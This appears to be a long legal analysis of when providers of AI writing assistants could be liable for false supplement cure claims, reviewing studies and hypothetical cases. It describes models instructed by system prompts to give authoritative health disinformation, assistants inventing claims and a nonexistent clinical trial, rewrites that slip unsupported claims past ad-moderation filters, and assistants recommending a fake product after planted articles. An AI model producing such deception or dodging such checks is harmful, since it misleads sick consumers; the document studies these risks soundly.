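Modi, Menz and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the System-Instruction Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models*, tested whether system instructions could make a model produce health disinformation. According to The ASCO Post's *Study Finds AI Chatbots Are Vulnerable to Spreading Malicious False Health Information*, they told five models to give incorrect answers in an authoritative, scientific tone, then asked each model ten health questions twice. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.2 and Grok Beta each gave disinformation in all 20 answers, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in eight. The false answers included claims that diets cure cancer and that garlic can replace antibiotics, which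 are similar to claims supplement sellers make.

The researchers also looked at the GPT Store, where OpenAI lets the public share customized versions of ChatGPT. Chatbots there gave disinformation 97% of the time, according to RT's *AI Chatbot Safeguards Fail to Stop Health Disinformation*.

The test was more extreme than most commercial cases because the models were told outright to give wrong answers. A supplement company would be more likely to tell its assistant to be enthusiastic about its products, and the study did not measure the effect of such an instruction. An openly dishonest instruction is also easier for a provider to detect, yet four of the five models followed it every time.

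### Adding a claim that nobody supplied

The strongest evidence of invented supplement claims comes from AI assistants answering questions, not writing advertising. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Accuracy of an AI-Powered Search Engine*, researchers studied 540 Copilot responses about dietary supplements. In 52 of them (9.6%), Copilot attributed a statement to a source that did not contain it. Most of these statements were about the supplement's health effects.

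A ten percent error rate would be serious in advertising, where each false health claim could be a violation by the seller. But the figure can't be applied directly to sales copy, which might include more invented benefits because it is meant to persuade, or fewer because a short product description contains fewer claims.

More often, Copilot repeated claims from the websites it cited without evaluating them. Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots* (November 2026) describes a similar problem with six chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers at the university asked them common questions about Alzheimer's disease, autism and cerebral palsy, all of which have links to stem cell treatment, and the chatbots directed users to potentially misleading information from private medical providers. An assistant that searches the web while drafting an advertisement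 could therefore add a competitor's unsupported claim that the user did not supply.

Mistakes also seem more common in the areas where supplement sellers work. In February 2025, researchers asked five chatbots 50 questions each, chosen to push them toward misleading advice. They rated 49.6% of the 250 answers as problematic and 19.6% as highly problematic (Daily Sabah's *Popular AI chatbots often give problematic health advice*). The answers were best on vaccines and cancer, and worst on stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. The chatbots declined to answer only twice, according to The Spokesman-Review's *AI chatbots give misleading medical advice 50% of the time, study finds*.

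#### Sales copy for ordinary goods

Two studies measured what models add when they try to sell something, but neither used health products. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) compared a model's sales pitches before and after further training to win over customers. In one example, the original pitch did not mention what the product was made of, while the retrained model's pitch promised "high-quality materials". The researchers checked for misrepresentation with Section 5 in mind, and considered the phrase a gray area because it is vague but could raise buyers' expectations. A supplement pitch could change in the same way, from listing ingredients to promising effects on the body.

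The other study, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), is more reassuring about outright lies. The researchers told five leading models to steer shoppers toward sponsored books. About 61% of the shoppers chose a sponsored book, compared with 22% of those who used an ordinary search page. The models rarely made false statements, which increased by only about three percentage points, because they could largely succeed by choosing what to emphasize. But honest praise is easier for a book than for a worthless remedy, which has no real benefits to emphasize.

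*LLMs for Customized Marketing Content Generation and Evaluation at Scale* (2025) shows the form that human reviewers used to approve or reject advertisements. It includes an AI-written line saying that Athletic Greens, a powdered supplement, "packs essential vitamins and minerals for energy and health". That is closer to a function claim than a cure claim. Reviewers could reject a line for "Over Claim", among other reasons, so the form's designers expected some exaggeration.

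None of these studies measured how often an assistant adds a cure claim when a seller supplies only a product name and a list of ingredients. That test would be simple to run and would help show whether a false claim came from the seller or the model.

### Rewriting a claim in lawful terms

An assistant that declines to write "cures arthritis" might offer more cautious wording. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *R^3*, tested this kind of rewriting at Tencent, a Chinese internet company whose advertising platform rejects many video advertisements for breaking its rules. They gave several models the text of about 1,000 rejected advertisements and the rules each had broken, and asked for a compliant version. Tencent's automated moderation system then judged whether the new text passed.

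| Model | All rejected advertisements made compliant | Misleading exaggerations made compliant |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, a small general model | 50% | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 77% | 66% |
| Tencent's specially trained model | 86% | 76% |

Misleading exaggerations were harder to fix than the use of statistics, superlatives such as "No. 1", or absolute terms such as "essential". They are also the category most like false health claims. Tencent's example is a cream that promises to make people look "20 years younger instantly". A model can often fix a superlative by deleting a word, but an exaggerated benefit may be the whole point of the advertisement.

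The scores also do not show whether a rewritten claim has the substantiation that US health law requires, because the models were given the advertisement and the platform's rules but not the seller's evidence. Tencent also trained its model to change as few sentences as possible and keep the advertiser's message, even though the message itself is the problem when a product does not work. Changing "relieves arthritis pain" to "supports healthy joints" might satisfy a filter for forbidden words, but the seller would still lack evidence for the claim.

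Rewriting is therefore the most ambiguous of the three behaviors. It helps an honest seller who has good evidence for a modest claim and does not know the rules, but it could also help a dishonest seller make an unsupported claim harder to notice.

### Providers' rules and actual misuse

Providers publish usage policies for their customers, and some also publish specifications of how their models should behave. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) reproduces an earlier version of OpenAI's usage policy, which required users to comply with applicable laws and not to share output to "defraud, scam, spam, mislead" or otherwise harm others. A seller who knowingly published a false cure claim would have broken both rules. It is less clear whether a seller who sincerely believed the claim would have broken the second, although Section 5 applies to that seller too.

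*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested how closely models followed their own developers' specifications, using 20 generated prompts for each rule and the developer's own model to judge the responses. Anthropic's model complied about 82% of the time and OpenAI's about 76%. Google's complied 64% of the time, but it was tested against rules written in 2022 for Sparrow, a research chatbot. One of OpenAI's models did worse on the rule about regulated advice, which includes medical advice.

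The researchers deliberately included difficult prompts, so these percentages are not failure rates for ordinary use. The automated judges also made mistakes, such as marking responses as violations for explaining how to perform CPR. The materials include a supplement company's request for health claims that have no evidence behind them, along with a good and a bad answer to guide the judge. However, the researchers did not report a separate compliance rate for supplement requests.

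Some safeguards do not depend on the model's own judgment. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added filters that detect requests related to cybersecurity, biology or chemistry and pass them to another model, as *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions* describes. These filters do not cover advertising, and a filter that detects a subject does not check whether a claim is true. The study also examined the risk that filters block health questions that are safe to answer. A filter that blocked all supplement copy would similarly stop honest sellers from getting help with lawful function claims.

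There is much less public evidence of what real sellers do with these systems. Ashley Hopkins, senior author on the 2025 study of customized chatbots, predicted that people would exploit them "for financial gain or to cause harm" (Cyprus Mail's *It's too easy to make AI chatbots lie about health information* (2025)). The closest real case Yu and colleagues mention involves a nonexistent smart wristband. In 2026, investigators found that paid services had published many promotional articles about it online, and several AI assistants then recommended it as a top choice.

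Researchers made all of the requests in the refusal tests. A provider can learn from the tests what its assistant is likely to write, but not how many sellers are asking for false cure claims or who they are. In the Rytr case, the FTC had to get that kind of information from the company's records.

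## A general assistant drafts a cure claim: the doctrine applied

No court has decided whether the provider of a general assistant is liable under the FTC Act when a seller publishes a cure claim that the assistant drafted. A hypothetical case shows how the answer changes with who supplied the claim and what the provider knew. A seller of turmeric capsules asks an assistant for a product page, and the page says that the capsules reverse arthritis. The seller has no reliable evidence for this but publishes the page anyway, and people with arthritis buy the capsules. The other facts differ in four versions:

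- In the polishing version, the seller types the claim and asks for better wording.
- In the invention version, the seller types only the product's name. The assistant writes that the capsules reverse arthritis and cites a clinical trial that never took place.
- In the template version, the provider also sells a template for supplement copy, which it promotes for writing persuasive health claims. The seller uses it for the page.
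- In the high-volume version, the provider's logs show that the seller's account generates 5,000 cure claims a month, and consumers have complained to the provider about the published pages. The provider keeps serving the account.

The seller has violated Section 5 in every version, so the FTC could prove that someone had published the text, something it did not allege against Rytr.

The FTC could argue that the provider is liable under the means-and-instrumentalities doctrine because it supplied false marketing material, because its product is inherently deceptive, or because it knew or had reason to know what the seller would do. Under the advertising agency test, the provider is liable only if it actively participated in the deception and knew or had reason to know that the claim was false.

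### Bouck v. Meta

The closest ruling so far is *Bouck v. Meta Platforms*, a federal case in California about AI-written investment advertisements. Chief Judge Richard Seeborg issued the decision in March 2026, and the Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026) reprints much of it. Scammers used Facebook and Instagram advertisements to draw people into WhatsApp groups, then persuaded them there to buy nearly worthless shares in a Chinese education company. The investors who sued alleged that the scammers made the advertisements with Meta's own tools, including Advantage+ Creative, which uses generative AI to produce new text and images for advertisers.

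Seeborg allowed claims for negligence, unjust enrichment, and aiding and abetting fraud to go ahead. He reasoned that language the tool generated was "the creation of Meta". He also thought Meta could have learned of the fraud from its automated review of the advertisements, or even from the scammers' prompts.

The ruling has limited authority. Seeborg had to assume that the investors' allegations were true, and in June he dismissed the case because federal securities law barred it, according to *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (Goldman, 2026). The claims also arose under California law, and Meta displayed the advertisements in addition to helping write them. But Seeborg addressed two questions that the FTC left unanswered when it cancelled the Rytr order: who is the author of AI-written text, and whether a company knows about content that only its software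 has processed.

### The seller supplies the claim

In the polishing version, the page already falsely promises to reverse arthritis when the assistant starts editing. The provider has not supplied the deceptive material, so the FTC would have trouble applying *Regina*.

An assistant may do more than polish, however. Seeborg described an experiment in which a Reuters journalist asked Advantage+ Creative for an advertisement asking users if they were "interested in making 10% weekly returns". Some of the results repeated the journalist's phrase, but others offered "steady weekly income with our proven system", where the tool had added the word "proven".

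Seeborg attributed all the new language to Meta, although he accepted that the tool would not have written it without a scammer's "inspiration". That attribution goes too far when the new words only restate the user's claim, but not when they add a factual claim. If the assistant changed "reverses arthritis" to "clinically proven to reverse arthritis", the FTC could challenge the claim of proof separately, as it did against Marketing Architects. For that phrase, the provider would be in the same position as in the invention version.

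A general assistant is not inherently deceptive, because people use it honestly for many purposes. The FTC would have to argue that the request itself gave the provider reason to know what the seller planned. This argument has some force, because someone who asks for a product page presumably means to publish it, and an experienced copywriter would ask for evidence that a capsule reverses arthritis. In *Bouck*, Seeborg thought a request for an advertisement with "a celebrity, a secret chat room, and the promise of unfathomable riches" raised a factual question about Meta's knowledge.

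But Seeborg relied on the advertisements being "facially ridiculous". One offered daily returns three to four times as high as the average annual return on US shares. False health claims are often harder to recognize, and a reasonable company with millions of users does not have an employee read every request. The provider should therefore win if the only evidence against it is a single request. It should also win under the agency test, because the Ninth Circuit ties an agency's duty of care to the size of its role, and improving the style of a sentence is a small part of the deception.

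### The model invents the claim

The FTC has its best argument that a draft is the provider's own statement when the model invents the claim. In that version, the seller typed a name, and the model added a disease, a cure and a clinical trial. General assistants do add details that users didn't supply. When Lekas asked ChatGPT for five fictional reviews of a company selling blue jeans, the reviews praised things he had not mentioned, such as durability and fast shipping.

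The provider might answer that its customers have accepted responsibility for the output. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026), a study of the terms of generative AI services, found that these terms place responsibility solely on the user. The study argues against this because the output also depends on the model, which the company alone determines. A contract between the provider and the seller also does not bind the FTC or the people who buy the capsules.

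The provider might also argue that its model only rearranges what other people have written. Baughman (2026), in *Defamation by chatbot*, borrows a reply from the law professor Eugene Volokh that people also build sentences from words and patterns they have encountered, and are still responsible for the defamatory ones. Baughman has an interest in the question because her firm represents Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist who is suing Google over false accusations by its chatbot. In July 2026 a Delaware judge let his case proceed under ordinary defamation rules and left the new questions about AI for later (Claims Journal, *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit*, 2026).

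Holyoak attributed any misrepresentation in Rytr's output to the user, but that view is hard to apply here because the seller chose neither the cure claim nor the trial. Nobody at the provider meant to invent them, but deception does not require intent. Factual claims that the seller neither supplied nor requested are better treated as the provider's own statements. The set-aside order weighs against this view, but the Commission gave no reasons on this question.

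Some requests fall between polishing a seller's claim and inventing one. A seller who asks for "a strong health benefit" without naming one wants a claim but leaves the tool to choose it. Direct Alternatives also commissioned persuasive advertising from Marketing Architects, and the FTC still charged Marketing Architects over the claims and customers it made up.

If the invented cure claim is the provider's own statement, the provider has supplied false material that a seller used to deceive consumers, and the FTC does not have to show what the provider knew about the seller. This is harsh on a provider whose model may have made one such error in millions of answers. Regina, by contrast, compiled its price lists deliberately, and Applied Food Sciences had months to check its study. A court might therefore ask whether the provider at least had reason to expect that its model would produce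 false claims and that consumers would see them. The FTC could probably show this, because language models are well known to invent studies.

The FTC would not succeed in arguing that the provider knew the seller's plans, because a product name gives no sign of dishonesty. Liability under the advertising-agency test is a closer question. The assistant wrote the whole claim, so participation is easy to show, but the provider may not have had reason to know that the trial was fictitious. The FTC could argue that software can check whether a cited study exists and that this takes no medical expertise. The provider would reply that the test was developed for agencies whose employees read what they wrote.

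#### The seller's chance to review the draft

The provider would also argue that the seller read the page and decided to publish it. The older cases mostly reject this defense. In *Winsted*, *Regina* and the Shell case, other businesses also decided what to put in front of consumers, and this did not excuse the supplier. A seller's decision to publish the invented cure unchanged therefore does not excuse the provider, and both companies can be liable.

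The chain breaks if the seller replaces the assistant's claim with a different one, because consumers never see the provider's statement. A specific warning might also break it. The commissioners in the Shell case disagreed about whether the company had warned its customers clearly enough. A note next to the draft saying "I could not find this trial, so do not publish this claim" would be much clearer than anything in Shell's brochures.

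General warnings that AI makes mistakes are less useful to the provider, even though they helped OpenAI win a defamation case in Georgia in May 2025. ChatGPT had summarized a lawsuit for a journalist and falsely included an accusation of embezzlement against a radio host, Mark Walters. The court found that, given ChatGPT's warnings, no reasonable person could have taken the output as fact, and that OpenAI's extensive work to reduce such errors showed it had not been negligent (Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026)). Walters also failed to show that the journalist had believed the summary (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025)).

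The journalist in *Walters* saw ChatGPT's warnings, but someone reading the turmeric page sees none and may not know that an AI system wrote it. The decision therefore helps a provider more when only the user reads the text than when the user publishes it.

### The provider sells a template

The template version raises the question of whether to look for honest uses of the template or of the whole assistant. If the whole assistant counts, the provider can always point to the essays and emails that other customers write with it. Lekas thought singling out a feature makes little sense, because ChatGPT had written his jeans reviews without a special review option.

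The cases nevertheless favor judging the template separately. In *Peerless*, the court asked what customers mainly used the punchboards for, not whether the company had other honest business. The FTC took the same approach when it sued Rytr and when it cancelled the order. In 2025 the FTC wrote that the Rytr "platform" had honest uses, but the only one it named was drafting a review. A provider that labels a template and promotes it for one kind of text has chosen a use for it, unlike a provider that offers an empty text box. But under this approach, a provider could avoid scrutiny by removing the label, even if its assistant kept writing the same claims.

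Judged on its own, a template for supplement copy is probably not inherently deceptive, because it has honest uses. Sellers with good evidence may advertise health benefits, and a persuasive claim can be true. But if the template had fields for which disease the product cured and how quickly, and none for evidence, the FTC could argue that its main use was to produce unsupported claims.

The template might also contain fixed wording such as "clinically proven to reverse". Like the company whose telemarketing scripts the FTC challenged in *National Housewares*, the provider would then have written a false claim itself, before any seller used the template. Hidden instructions telling the model to promise strong medical results would have almost the same effect, because the false claims would follow from the provider's directions.

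The provider's advertising matters too. A provider may lawfully offer to help write persuasive health claims, but it invites customers to break the law if it offers to help write cure claims for products that do not work. The FTC could cite *Grokster*, in which promoting an unlawful use was enough for liability. But that is a copyright case, and the FTC's 2025 standard refers to what "the person" who receives the product will do with it. The FTC would have to persuade a court that it is enough for the provider to know what customers in general will do.

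Under the agency test, a provider that designs a template participates more than one that only improves a seller's wording. But it may have no more reason to know that the seller's claim is false, unless the template or the model supplies that claim.

### One account generates 5,000 cure claims a month

An account that generates 5,000 cure claims a month produces one about every nine minutes, day and night. Such a volume can have an honest explanation. A company building a filter for an advertising platform might need thousands of false claims to train it, and researchers who test assistants send them requests that look just like a dishonest seller's. The logs also do not record whether anyone published the text.

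The complaints fill these gaps. If a customer writes that the capsules did nothing and links to the seller's page, the provider can compare the page with the text in its logs. Once an employee has read the complaint, the provider is in much the same position as Waltham, whose officers ignored complaints about their licensee for months. Continuing to serve the account would make the provider liable under the FTC's 2025 standard and would also satisfy Ferguson's stricter wording, which required the supplier to have actual knowledge of the violation.

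The provider's best remaining argument, based on *Central Bank*, is that Section 5 does not cover aiding and abetting. The Commission did not accept this limit in 2025, but a court still could.

The agency test also favors the FTC because the provider knows about the false claims and its assistant wrote them. No court has decided whether software's work counts as a company's active participation, but there is little reason to treat it differently from the company's own work once the company knows what the software is producing. The *LeadClick* test fits less well because the provider can close the account but, unlike LeadClick, cannot reject or edit the seller's pages.

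#### Automated flags

The case is harder if no one has complained and the only warning is a software flag on the account's requests. Most providers probably depend on automated flagging. *Terms of (Ab)Use* found that only four of the providers it studied even hinted at human involvement in moderation decisions.

Meta argued in *Bouck* that it did not know what the advertisements said because its review was largely automated. Judge Seeborg called this argument "confounding". He wrote that Meta had chosen to use software for the task and could not then claim that "it had no idea what was going on". He accepted that routinely reviewing an advertisement does not usually give a company actual knowledge of a fraud, but thought these advertisements were so absurd that a jury could infer Meta knew.

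Goldman criticizes Seeborg for only superficially addressing the question of when a machine knows something. Tushnet (2026), in *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says*, argues that Meta lacked specific knowledge and that the ruling lets general knowledge of fraud on the platform substitute for it. Their criticism is strongest where the law requires actual knowledge, as California's rule on aiding and abetting does. Under the FTC's 2025 standard, reason to know is enough, and the results of a company's own software can give the company that reason.

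How much a flag proves depends on how often flags are wrong. Suppose a provider receives a million marketing requests a month, of which 1,000 ask for unsupported cure claims. A filter that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the others would produce 900 correct flags and 9,990 false ones. Only about one flag in twelve would be correct, so a single flag would not give the provider reason to know that a customer planned to deceive anyone.

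Thousands of flags on one account are much stronger evidence, but they may all result from the same mistake. A filter that reacts to the word "arthritis" could flag every request from a charity for arthritis patients. So repeated flags should give the provider a reason to investigate. If the provider investigates and finds thousands of cure claims for a supplement on sale, or does not investigate within a reasonable time, it has reason to know. This conclusion applies the definition of reason to know to flags, and no court has adopted it in a Section 5 case.

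### The worry that monitoring creates liability

If flags can prove knowledge, a provider might decide it is safer not to look for false claims. Tushnet criticizes *Bouck* on this ground, arguing that the ruling penalizes Meta for having automated review instead of no review. Congress enacted Section 230 partly because websites faced the same problem.

Promises to monitor carry another risk. In October 2026 a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay the state $25 billion, mostly over privacy violations but also because Meta had said it removed misinformation and hate speech but left some of it up. The Cato Institute's *Your Speech Will Pay for New Mexico's $25 Billion Meta Penalty* objects that errors are unavoidable when a company moderates billions of posts, and that Mark Zuckerberg had acknowledged this in one of the statements the jury found deceptive. A provider would take a similar risk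 by advertising that its assistant never writes false health claims.

But ignorance offers less protection than it seems to. Seeborg held that Meta might have acquired knowledge from the prompts before any review, so switching off the review would not have removed the evidence. The provider in the high-volume version would still have the logs, billing records and complaints. It would also lose the benefit of showing that it had tried to prevent harm, which helped OpenAI in *Walters*. In the agency cases, the FTC has refused to reward advertisers' agents for failing to check.

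A provider that receives no complaints and keeps few records still has the incentive. In *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts*, Rinkerman (2026) lists whether AI companies must look for likely misuse and badly motivated users among the core unsettled issues in recent chatbot litigation. The FTC could reduce the problem by stating that it will not treat a flag as knowledge if the provider investigates promptly and acts on what it finds. Its order against Marketing Architects contains a comparable defense for an agency that makes reasonable inquiries.

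### Results under each test

The table assumes that the FTC can prove the seller published the page. "Probable" and "unlikely" refer to the provider's liability.

| Version | False material | Inherently deceptive product | Knowledge of the seller's plans | Advertising agency test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polishing | Unlikely, unless the assistant adds a factual claim | No | Unlikely from one request | Unlikely |
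| Invention | Probable, although the set-aside order points the other way | No | No | Open: should the provider have known that the trial was fictitious? |
| Template | Probable if the template or its hidden instructions contain false claims | Unlikely if the template has substantial honest uses | Open: is it enough to promote an unlawful use to customers in general? | Open: depends on who supplied the claim |
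| High volume | Probable for claims the assistant added | No | Probable once staff have read the complaints; open if there are only flags | Probable on knowledge, but courts have not ruled on participation by software |

### Section 230 and text that a model writes

Even if the FTC can satisfy one of these tests, the provider may invoke Section 230, which protects an online service only from liability for content that others supply. On the natural reading, that protection covers the seller's words but not the made-up cure and trial that the model adds.

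Several people with reason to favor broad protection accept this reading. According to Brown's *Does Section 230 Protect AI*, one is Chris Cox, the former congressman who co-wrote the law. Semafor reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate hearing in 2023 that he did not think Section 230 was "even the right framework" for his company's product. Scholars have been more cautious. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) says courts might exclude language models from protection, but concludes that much depends on how the law develops.

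The opposing argument is that an AI model is a neutral tool because it works the same way for honest and dishonest users, and its output depends on what they type. National Law Review's *Bouck Could Make It Easier to Sue Tech Companies* suggests that this reasoning should protect generative tools, just as it protects tools that only help an advertisement reach more people. The data-privacy lawyer Collin Walke told Fortune (2025) that courts have stretched Section 230 as far as possible to protect platforms and will keep doing so.

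Two decisions that Seeborg issued on the same day show where this argument is strong and where it is weak. In *Suddeth v. Meta Platforms*, financial professionals sued because scammers had used their names and pictures in fake advertisements. They alleged that Meta's software had spread the advertisements, but not that it had helped write them. Seeborg held that Section 230 barred most of their claims because the scammers alone had created the false endorsements (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Class Action Complaint with Leave to Amend*, 2026). In *Bouck*, where the plaintiffs alleged that Meta's tool had written some of the false statements, Section 230 did not defeat the claims at that stage.

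Neutrality is a good defense when a tool distributes a false claim, but a poor one when the tool writes it. The *Accusearch* test supports this conclusion, because in the version where the model invents the cure, that false cure is what makes the page unlawful. Goldman similarly infers from *Bouck* that Section 230 may still cover text that a model copies word for word from a user or another source, but not newly created text.

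On this reading, Section 230 would not protect the provider in the invention version, or in the template version if the template or model supplied the claim. It would offer more protection in the polishing version, because the unlawful part of the page came from the seller. In the high-volume version, protection would depend on how much the model had added. If the seller had supplied every claim, the FTC would have to argue, as it did successfully against LeadClick, that it was challenging the provider's own conduct in continuing to serve the account.

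Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) cites *Ryan v. X Corp.*, a 2024 ruling that a website did not lose its protection by using generative AI to moderate content. A provider can therefore add a filter for cure claims without giving up whatever protection it has. The law firm says courts have yet to settle the wider question of generated content, and many plaintiffs avoid it by challenging an AI system's design instead of what it published.

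A provider that loses on Section 230 early in a case may also have to wait to appeal. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held in *California v. Meta* that a company cannot immediately appeal a ruling that denies it Section 230 protection (Cope, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*). The case would continue in the meantime, and the FTC could demand the logs and complaints that show what the provider knew.

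#### The link between authorship and immunity

The investors in *Bouck* defeated Meta's Section 230 defense by arguing that Meta had helped write the advertisements. The same argument then lost them the case, because it based their suit on Meta's own false statements about securities, and federal law barred them from bringing such a suit under state law. The FTC would not have this problem with a cure claim. If the text is the provider's own, Section 230 does not apply, and the FTC can use the false-material theory without proving what the provider knew about the seller.

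But the FTC would have to depart from its 2025 order, which did not treat the model's reviews as Rytr's own. If model output counts as the user's content, a provider could quote the order to argue that the cure claim came from "another" content provider. A court would not have to accept this argument, but the FTC would need to explain why it had changed its position.

### Warnings, refusals, rewording and account closure

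The value of a safeguard depends on where the false claim came from:

| Safeguard | Polishing | Invention | Template | High volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Tells the seller that the claim needs evidence | Useful if it identifies the invented trial; a general disclaimer does little | Does little if the provider's advertising contradicts it | Shows that the provider recognized the problem, which hurts it if service continues |
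| Refusal | Removes the assistant's contribution | Prevents the false claim if the model declines to state benefits it was not given | Supports the argument that the template is for honest claims | Helps only if it stops most requests; repeated attempts are evidence of the seller's plans |
| Lawful rewording | Removes the cure claim, but the seller needs evidence for the new one | Does not cure the invention if the milder benefit is also made up | Makes honest use more likely to be the main use | May help the seller hide an unsupported claim |
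| Account closure | Excessive after one request | Does not fix the model | Does not fix the template | Ends the supply, and matters most here |

In the invention version, the assistant's simplest precaution is to ask what evidence the seller has, or to leave a blank where the health benefit would go. An honest seller could still fill in the blank. If a seller filled it with a false cure claim, the claim would be the seller's own, as in the polishing version.

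Rewording needs more care because the seller may assume that the new sentence is safe to publish. If the assistant changes "reverses arthritis" to "supports healthy joints", it should tell the seller what it changed and that the new claim also needs evidence. If it doesn't disclose the change, the provider could also face a complaint from its own customer. Hidden steering of this kind could be deceptive under the FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), although truthful statements about the model's aims may avoid the problem. A visible note about the change and a published policy on health claims would probably be enough.

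Closing the account is the clearest response in the high-volume version, but the provider should first ask the customer for an explanation, because the account might belong to a researcher or a company training a filter. The provider could stop generating health claims for the account until the customer answers. Closure may not protect many consumers, since a dishonest seller can open another account or switch to a different assistant. But it would end the provider's own part in the deception, and *Waltham Watch* shows the danger of delay.

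## State authorities, competitors and later Commissions: who could still sue

Parties other than the FTC could also sue the provider of an AI writing tool. A state attorney general could bring a similar case under state consumer protection law. A supplement maker that loses sales to a rival's false cure claim could sue under the Lanham Act, the federal statute on trademarks and false advertising. A later Commission could return to the theory that the FTC abandoned in 2025.

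### State consumer protection statutes

Every state and the District of Columbia has authorized its attorney general to enforce a statute against unfair or deceptive practices (Open Casebook, *Consumer Protection and State Attorneys General*, 2026). Attorneys general can also demand information before they sue. That power would be useful against an AI provider, because the best evidence of what a seller asked the tool for is in the provider's logs.

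Most states adopted these statutes in the 1960s and 1970s, using wording that the FTC or a national conference on uniform laws had suggested, according to the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon. Many legislatures also instructed courts to consider how the FTC and federal courts interpret Section 5. Florida's courts must give those interpretations "great weight", while Arizona's may use them as a guide.

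A state could therefore cite *Winsted* and *Regina*, and a provider could cite the set-aside order. If the model invented the cure claim, the two older decisions should count for more than the order because they come from courts. State judges also interpret their own states' statutes and may disagree with the FTC.

A provider might object that its customers are businesses, not consumers. Vermont's Supreme Court rejected a similar objection in 1991. The state had accused International Collection Service, a debt collector, of deceiving the businesses it solicited as clients. A trial court dismissed the case because it thought the attorney general could not sue over deception between businesses, and the Supreme Court reversed that decision. Other states have had larger gaps in their laws. Michigan's statute did not cover deception by a business with a state or federal license until the state's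 Supreme Court overturned two earlier rulings in July 2026 (Michigan Department of Attorney General (2026)).

State courts do not always use the FTC's name for this kind of liability, and some have required more than the FTC does. In *Emery v. Visa* (2002), merchants had mailed people invitations to play foreign lotteries and pay with Visa cards. A California appeals court held that Visa was not liable under the state's unfair competition law because it had not participated in the mailings or controlled them. That test is closer to *LeadClick* than to *Winsted*, and it would help a provider that cannot edit a seller's page. But some states are willing to use the FTC's doctrine, as four did when they joined its complaint against WPATH.

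#### Arizona, California and Iowa

Arizona, California and Iowa have all sued OpenAI over ChatGPT since October 2026. Their general consumer statutes differ in what the state must prove about knowledge and in how much a violation can cost:

| State | Knowledge | Maximum civil penalty per violation |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | For a penalty, the violator knew or should have known that its conduct was of the prohibited kind | $10,000 |
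| California | Under the false advertising law, the defendant knew, or with reasonable care should have known, that the statement was untrue or misleading; the unfair competition law has no general knowledge requirement | $2,500 under each law |
| Iowa | For an injunction or refunds, the state need not show that the defendant knew a claim was false | $40,000 |

States can seek these penalties for a first violation, which the FTC usually cannot do. If each of the 5,000 cure claims in the high-volume version were a separate violation, the maximum for one month would be $50 million in Arizona and $200 million in Iowa. Actual penalties would be far lower, because a state could count only claims that reached its own consumers, and judges seldom impose the maximum.

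Iowa's statute also has a substantiation rule. A business that advertises a product's benefits must have a reasonable basis for the claim when making it, and must prove that it had one. If an AI tool invented the claim that turmeric capsules reverse arthritis, and a court treated this as the provider's own advertising claim, the provider would have to produce evidence for it. But a court could also decide that only the seller advertised the capsules.

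### State action against AI providers

State officials have already acted against AI providers over harmful health output, but those cases concern chatbots' responses to their own users, not what sellers publish.

In December 2025, dozens of attorneys general warned OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and other companies that "delusional" chatbot responses might violate state law, as Ronil reported in *State AGs tell AI companies to fix “delusional” chatbots*. The attorneys general asked for independent testing before release and notification of users who had seen harmful responses.

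In May 2026, Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies, accusing it of practicing medicine without a license. The company's Character.AI service lets people talk to fictional characters. A state investigator had found one called Emilie, described as "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." When he described symptoms of depression, Emilie offered an assessment and gave him an invalid Pennsylvania license number. Users had interacted with the character more than 45,500 times (TechTarget's *Pennsylvania vs. Character.AI* (2026)). The company points to its disclaimers, which tell users to treat everything characters say as fiction, according to AP's *Pennsylvania sues AI company* (2026).

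The case raises the same authorship question as the turmeric page. Character.AI lets users create characters, so the company may argue that a user chose Emilie's profession. The company would have more trouble blaming a user for the license number if the model made it up during the conversation.

Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June 2026, alleging that the company had concealed serious risks (McLaughlin 2026, *States Sue OpenAI, Claiming ChatGPT Gives Young Users Dangerous Advice*). On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits in their own courts. Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice (Levy 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Its petition cites parents who say that the chatbot told their teenage son a combination of drugs was safe and that he died after taking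 it (HPPR 2026, *Kansas attorney general and others move to sue OpenAI in state courts*). The states want financial penalties and changes to OpenAI's safety practices (TheWrap, *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns*). OpenAI replied that it had built protections for young users and would keep improving them.

California then sued OpenAI in November, accusing it of making deceptive safety claims and creating a public nuisance (AP, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026). The October and November cases are at an early stage. Democrats won the attorney general's office in Iowa and Kansas in the midterm elections, so new attorneys general will inherit two of them (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

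The states do not need means-and-instrumentalities liability in these cases, because OpenAI made its safety claims to the public and ChatGPT gave its answers directly to users. A ruling that OpenAI exaggerated ChatGPT's safety would have little bearing on a seller's advertisement. A state suing over an invented cure claim could make much more use of a ruling that ChatGPT's medical advice is OpenAI's own statement.

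### Competitors and the Lanham Act

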